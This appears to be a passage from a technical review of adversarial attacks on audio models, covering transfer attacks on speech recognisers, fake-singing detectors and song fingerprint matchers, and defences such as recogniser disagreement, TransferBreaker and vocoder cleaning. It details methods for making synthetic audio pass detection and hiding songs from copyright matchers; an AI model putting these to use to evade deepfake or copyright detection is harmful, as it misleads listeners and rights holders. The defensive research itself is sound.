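The attacks aimed for a chosen sentence, but Jin and colleagues counted a success whenever more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong, so the results measure untargeted transfer. Loudness can't explain the improvement for the first two attacks, because their perturbations didn't get any louder, but it may explain some of the improvement for FAAG. All the perturbations were strong. At 8.8 dB, they have 13% of the speech's power.

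Jin and colleagues believe that the lower layers of a speech network describe basic acoustic patterns that all recognisers need, while higher layers depend more on how a particular network was built and trained. In their tests, the benefit shrank as they took features from deeper layers, and WavLM's features worked better than those of Wav2Vec2 or HuBERT. But pulling the features towards a recording of another sentence may also add something like a faint second voice, which could confuse any recogniser. Mixing in that recording at the same SNR would test this, but they don't include such a test.

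Liao and colleagues use features from two versions of a speech network, one only pretrained and one also fine-tuned to detect fake singing. Features from the pretrained version's last layer distinguished fake from real singing no better than chance. Those from the fine-tuned version separated the two well, especially in the middle layers. The attack keeps the song's features in the pretrained network close to their original values while pushing those in the fine-tuned network away from theirs. This is meant to preserve the singing and remove the evidence that other detectors would also use.

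On average, 89% of the fakes passed as genuine, compared with 76% for the best earlier attack. In a listening test, 20 people with a background in music could not distinguish about three-quarters of the altered clips from the originals.

The attack also includes a "detour". Before each update, it takes a trial step that changes the pretrained features, and it computes the main gradient from there. In tests on one kind of detector, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with the detour and 85.7% without it. A random trial step lowered the rate to 75.2%, so adding randomness doesn't always help. In the paper's main comparison, however, a baseline that also uses the two feature goals without the detour averages 61% on the same kind of detector. The detour therefore adds either one point or about 25, depending on the comparison, and the descriptions of the two baselines don't explain the difference.

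The June 2026 attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* puts the perturbation itself into the features. With $E$ for the WavLM encoder and $V$ for the vocoder, the altered audio is

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|}\le\rho$$

The number $\rho$ limits the change relative to the size of the original features. Other terms discourage sudden jumps in the features and extra high-frequency sound. All output passes through the vocoder, which tends to produce speech-like sound, so the attack is less able to use sample-level details that affect only one recogniser.

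On the surrogate, Whisper-small, this attack produced a WER of 75%, compared with 79% for the best gradient attack on the waveform. On models not used to create the attack, its WER was on average 26.6 points higher than the strongest baseline's. Its advantage therefore seems to come from better transfer rather than from doing more damage to the surrogate.

Rebuilding the audio causes few of the errors. Without the attack loss, the same process gave a WER of only 6.6%, close to the 4.75% for clean speech. This control doesn't show what a random feature change of the same size would do. The comparison with waveform attacks is also less direct than it would be with a shared perturbation budget, because the researchers matched the attacks by a minimum predicted sound quality. The feature attack was well above that minimum, scoring 3.5 out of 5 on one measure, while the two strongest gradient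 attacks on the waveform scored 2.5. A vocoder can change many samples without an audible difference, so the same audio would be rated very differently under a limit on sample changes.

The three studies used different layers, but they also targeted different kinds of shared information. Speech recognisers must process similar acoustic detail, which the lower layers capture. Detectors of fake singing learn similar information about synthetic sound, which is concentrated in the middle layers after fine-tuning. A feature-based attack should fail when the target does not use the features that the attack changes, as the perturbations computed on CLAP failed against Chromaprint.

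### The comparison with moving peaks

An attack on song matching could also average the overlap loss over several grids. In the earlier example of a peak at bin 0, these could be the original grid and two grids whose bins each cover two of the original bins. As before, adding magnitudes ignores phase.

| State of the peak | Original grid | Bins 0 and +1 joined | Bins −1 and 0 joined | Average loss |
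|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Moved one bin | 0 | 9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Moved two bins, lead of 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Moved two bins, lead of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-bin shift no longer looks like a success. The average also shows that a match remains in the third row, where the robust loss with a margin of 1 is already zero. Averaging over grids can therefore impose much the same requirement as the robust loss, without a formula for how far or how clearly a peak must move.

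The robust loss needs one spectrogram instead of three, and it covers every position in its narrow window. An average covers only the grids the attacker included. If none of them resembles the target's grid, a low average loss is as misleading as a low loss on the surrogate alone.

Averaging doesn't require the attacker to know which feature matters, so it also works on a speech recogniser, where nobody can write down the equivalent of a peak and its neighbourhood. With learned features, the attacker doesn't even have to list the ways in which models may differ, but the attack then depends on what the encoder learned. WavLM was trained on speech, and its training doesn't reward encoding exactly where the peaks of a song lie. Against a peak matcher, a handwritten loss based on rough knowledge of the matcher's method may well transfer better than a perturbation of far more sophisticated features.

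## Defences that exploit or reduce transfer

When an attack fools one speech recogniser but not another, the two transcripts differ, and a defender can treat the difference as a warning. Zeng, Su and colleagues took this idea from software such as flight control systems in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). Several teams write the same program for such systems independently, so that a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

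### Recognisers that disagree

One detector protects a single recogniser, DeepSpeech 0.1.0, by running up to three others (DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe) on the same recording. It converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words that sound alike count as similar. It then scores how similar the protected recogniser's transcript is to each of the others, from 0 to 1, and a small classifier uses these scores to label the recording as normal or adversarial. For one attacked recording of "I wish you wouldn't", DeepSpeech 0.1.0 returned "a sight for sore eyes" and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 returned "I wish you live", while both commercial services got the words right.

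The researchers tested the detector on 2,400 ordinary recordings of read speech and 2,400 targeted attacks that all fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. With all three extra recognisers, it was 99.88% accurate, raising a false alarm on 0.04% of the ordinary recordings and missing 0.21% of the attacks. Even with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only extra recogniser, accuracy was 99.56%, which fits the later finding that exact phrases don't transfer between near-identical copies of DeepSpeech. But the extra recogniser has to be good at ordinary speech. Accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, which made too many mistakes.

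All these attacks were computed on a single recogniser. An attacker who knows about the detector can compute a perturbation on all its recognisers at once, or on surrogates for them. If the detector's recognisers all return the same false command, it has no disagreement to detect.

Zeng and colleagues anticipated this but had no such recordings, so they simulated the similarity scores, using a high score from an ordinary recording for each extra recogniser that the imagined attack fooled. A detector trained only on the real attacks caught 99.8% of the simulated attacks that fooled one extra recogniser, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on simulated attacks that fooled two brought accuracy to 97.2%, but false alarms rose to 3.5% of ordinary commands. If an attack fools all three extra recognisers, its scores look like those of an ordinary recording, so more training can't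 help.

The researchers thought such an attack would be difficult, if not impossible, for the foreseeable future. When they tried the CommanderSong method of extending a Kaldi attack to DeepSpeech, their recordings fooled only DeepSpeech. Fang and colleagues later hid ten short commands that worked on four commercial services. Their scoring doesn't show that any single recording fooled all four, which is what defeating this defence would take, but we can no longer safely assume that at least one recogniser will always get the words right.

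This kind of detector catches untargeted attacks more easily, because two garbled transcripts usually differ from each other. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector flagged more than 90% of recordings that loud noise had made unrecognisable to DeepSpeech. The noise was ordinary rather than adversarial, so the result also suggests that the detector can't distinguish an attack from background noise. Detection also doesn't recover the words, so an attacker who only wants to prevent transcription may be satisfied even if the attack is flagged.

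### Training against the public model

A defender can also try to make transfer fail. Nafez and colleagues consider an organisation that fine-tunes a public recogniser on its own recordings and keeps the result private. They fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, a Wav2Vec2 model and MMS) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The private copies had an average WER of 16.4% on clean speech. Perturbations computed on the public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, raised this to 92.6%.

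Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%. The feature-overlap hypothesis would predict this, since a fine-tuned copy starts with all the features of the public model.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the program computes a perturbation that fools the current model, then trains the model to transcribe the perturbed recording correctly. Adversarial training reduced the average WER under attack to 42.8%, while TransferBreaker, proposed by Nafez and colleagues, reduced it to 27.8%. TransferBreaker also had a lower WER on clean speech (18.9% compared with 20.3%).

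The main difference is that TransferBreaker computes many of its training perturbations on the public model, whose weights stay fixed. The argument for this uses a first-order approximation. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss of the private model and $\ell_b$ that of the public one. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell_t(x+\delta)\approx\ell_t(x)+\nabla\ell_t(x)\cdot\delta$$

If no sample may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging perturbation for the public model is approximately $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell_b(x)$. An attacker with full access to the private model would use the sign of $\nabla\ell_t(x)$ instead. The two attacks raise the private model's loss by about

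$$\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_t(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell_b(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell_t(x)\|_1$$

where the norm on the right is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Standard adversarial training has to reduce that whole sum. Training against the public model only has to reduce the response in one direction for each recording.

If a recording has two samples, the signs of the public model's gradient are $(+1,+1)$, and the private model's gradient is $(2,-2)$, then the public model's perturbation changes the private model's loss by $\varepsilon(2-2)=0$, while a direct attack raises it by $4\varepsilon$. Training against the public model therefore has no loss increase to reduce. Standard adversarial training would continue to shrink both components of the private model's gradient, which may reduce accuracy.

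The approximation leaves out curvature, and the test attacks took 50 steps, computing a new gradient at each one. Still, the measurements fit the argument. Under attack, the Polish copy of Whisper-medium had a WER of 44.0% after standard adversarial training and 22.4% after training against the public model's perturbations. Doubling the length of standard training reduced the WER only to 41.5%.

TransferBreaker also penalises shifts in the model's internal features:

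$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $h_t(x+\delta)$ is the output of the private model's encoder for the perturbed recording, $h_b(x)$ is the public model's output for the clean one, and $d$ is the number of values compared. The public model's output is a fixed reference. If both outputs could change, training could bring the penalty to zero by giving every recording the same features.

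### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows the method can apply it to the same public model with other recordings and compute perturbations on the resulting surrogate. The third part of TransferBreaker is meant to resist this. It computes about half of the training perturbations from a mixture of the public and private models' gradients, in which the private model's share starts small and grows to one half by the last step.

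The table shows the WER for each combination of parts, averaged over Polish and Portuguese copies of three of the recognisers:

| Training | Clean speech | Attack from the public model | Attack from an informed attacker's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
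| Public-model perturbations and feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Public-model and mixed perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three parts | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The first two parts together protect best against attacks made with the public model but poorly against those made with the surrogate. Adding mixed perturbations lowers the WER under the surrogate's attack by about 13 points and raises it under the public model's attack by about three. An informed attacker can find another direction to attack, which removes most of the advantage of defending one, so even the full method beats standard adversarial training by only two points in that case.

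Nafez and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knew about copies of Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec2 trained with the full method. The average WER was 26% when the attacker had only the public model, 45% with a surrogate trained on other recordings, 49% with a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random seed, and 58% with direct access. Random variation in training therefore made the untargeted attack about nine points less effective but didn't stop it, whereas it did stop attacks that tried to make DeepSpeech output exact phrases.

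Stronger transfer methods, such as random changes to the input, raised the WER under the public model's attack by less than four points. Combining six surrogates raised the WER under the informed attack by about two points. Those six were snapshots from a single training run, so a more varied set might raise it further.

The protection raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points, averaged over all the private copies. It also slows training, with one pass through the Polish data taking 5.2 hours for Whisper-medium, compared with 2.9 for standard adversarial training and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments didn't include targeted attacks.

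### A detector with several kinds of evidence

A single system can also combine several analyses of a recording, and a perturbation computed on a simpler surrogate may then change only one of them. *MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents TruMix, a detector that judges separately whether the speech and the background in a recording are real or synthetic. It examines the spectra of the estimated speech and the estimated background, WavLM features of the whole recording, and low-level traces in the waveform.

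The surrogate in the transfer test was a WavLM classifier trained on the same data as TruMix. The researchers used it to compute 4,000 perturbations meant to make recordings with synthetic parts pass as fully real, and 12.6% of them worked on TruMix. When they computed perturbations on TruMix itself, with the same method and budget, 95.4% worked.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that transfer may have been weak because the detector uses varied evidence. The results by type of recording point to another explanation, which is that the surrogate was poor at recognising synthetic backgrounds. Between 23% and 25% of the perturbations transferred when only the verdict on the speech had to change, compared with 0.9% when the verdict on the background had to change. The surrogate's error rate on backgrounds was 39%, where guessing gives 50%, so its gradient contained little information about how to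 disguise them. A fairer test would use a surrogate that judges backgrounds well, or try the same perturbations on a detector that uses only one kind of evidence.

The researchers also count "valid" evasions, in which the voice stays similar, the SNR is at least 20 dB and a speech recogniser still gets more than 80% of the words right. Only 1.1% of the transferred perturbations produced valid evasions, compared with 27% of the direct ones. This measure probably understates the threat. The recogniser got about half the words wrong in the transferred samples, but their average SNR was about 35 dB, so people could probably still understand the speech. The background sounds or the perturbations themselves may have caused the recogniser's errors.

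### Cleaning the recording first

Older defences alter the recording before recognition to destroy the perturbation. They also depend on failed transfer, because a perturbation computed on the recogniser alone has to work against a system that includes this cleaning step.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two such steps on DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso, a transformer recogniser. Randomised smoothing adds faint random noise to the recording. The other step reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and uses a vocoder to generate a new waveform from it. The table gives the WER under a targeted attack, measured against the attacker's phrase and against the words actually spoken. A successful attack produces a low WER against the attacker's phrase and a high WER against the spoken words.

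| Defence | DeepSpeech 2: attacker's phrase / spoken words | Espresso: attacker's phrase / spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% / 102% | 4% / 103% |
| Random noise | 80% / 99% | 25% / 103% |
| Vocoder | 102% / 48% | 100% / 37% |
| Vocoder, recogniser trained with noise | 102% / 37% | 102% / 16% |
| Same, attack computed through the vocoder | 93% / 98% | not tested |

The vocoder blocked the attacker's chosen phrase and recovered many of the spoken words. When the attacker included the vocoder in the gradient calculation, the vocoder no longer recovered those words, but it still blocked the phrase. It also raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate on clean speech from 10.9% to 14.1%. Each figure comes from only about 100 recordings.

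Newer cleaning methods did little better against transferred attacks. Nafez and colleagues put a speech denoiser in front of ordinary fine-tuned copies of Whisper-medium, and the WER under attack was 64% for Polish and 63% for Portuguese. A diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it step by step, lowered the WER to 52% and 54% but more than doubled the errors on clean speech. With TransferBreaker, the WER under attack was 24% and 22%.

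### What carries over to music matching

Saadatpanah and colleagues name adversarial training as an available defence for copyright matchers but don't test it. It needs trainable weights, so it can't be applied to a fixed peak-picking rule like audfprint's. For a neural fingerprint such as NMFP, the natural version would replace the noisy copy in the triplet loss with a clean segment plus a perturbation computed to push its embedding away. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe a precedent for images called DINOHash, a 96-bit hash made by adversarially fine-tuning the network DINOv2.

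The speech results matter most for fingerprints built on a public model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their best network from MuQ, which anyone can download, so an attacker could compute perturbations on MuQ as Nafez and colleagues did on public speech recognisers. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether such perturbations would transfer to the fine-tuned network.

Music may also be harder to defend than speech. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that a copyright matcher has to distinguish a vast number of recordings, many with similar features, and that defences for image classifiers work less well when there are many similar classes. A network trained to ignore larger changes to a song might also ignore real differences between songs, and so make more false matches.

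Peak matchers could also vary their analysis settings. An operator could fingerprint every song with several frame lengths and accept a match on any of them. A perturbation that moved peaks by one bin on one grid would then leave many peaks in place on the others. But each setting needs its own index, because hashes from different frame lengths aren't comparable. A single secret setting would need only one index, but an attacker could still use the robust loss or average over many grids.

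None of the attacks on music matchers described so far has been tested against such a defence. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, where CommanderSong's recordings stopped working when Zeng and colleagues changed one Kaldi setting, the frame subsampling factor, from 1 to 3. Those attacks had to produce exact commands, so attacks that only hide a song may be harder to disrupt.

Some indirect evidence supports combining different kinds of fingerprints. Perturbations computed on CLAP didn't stop Chromaprint from matching, and CLAP tolerates small pitch shifts that defeat Chromaprint. A service that accepted a match from either would catch both kinds of evasion. Adding audfprint to Chromaprint would help less, because the same small pitch shift defeats both.

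Adding matchers also adds false matches. To keep the total at 1% with two matchers, the operator could allow each 0.5%, but the stricter thresholds would miss more songs. This would be a problem for CLAP, which already misses many correct matches at a threshold that allows 1% false matches.

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured one combination, fingerprints with watermarks, which are hidden signals that a publisher adds before release. The two methods together identified 69% of altered image copies. For audio, fingerprints recognised more altered recordings than watermarks did. Their benchmark tests watermarks against routine processing, not deliberate removal, and it doesn't attack several audio fingerprints at once. To defeat a combined matcher, one altered track would have to get past every fingerprint in it and still sound acceptable.
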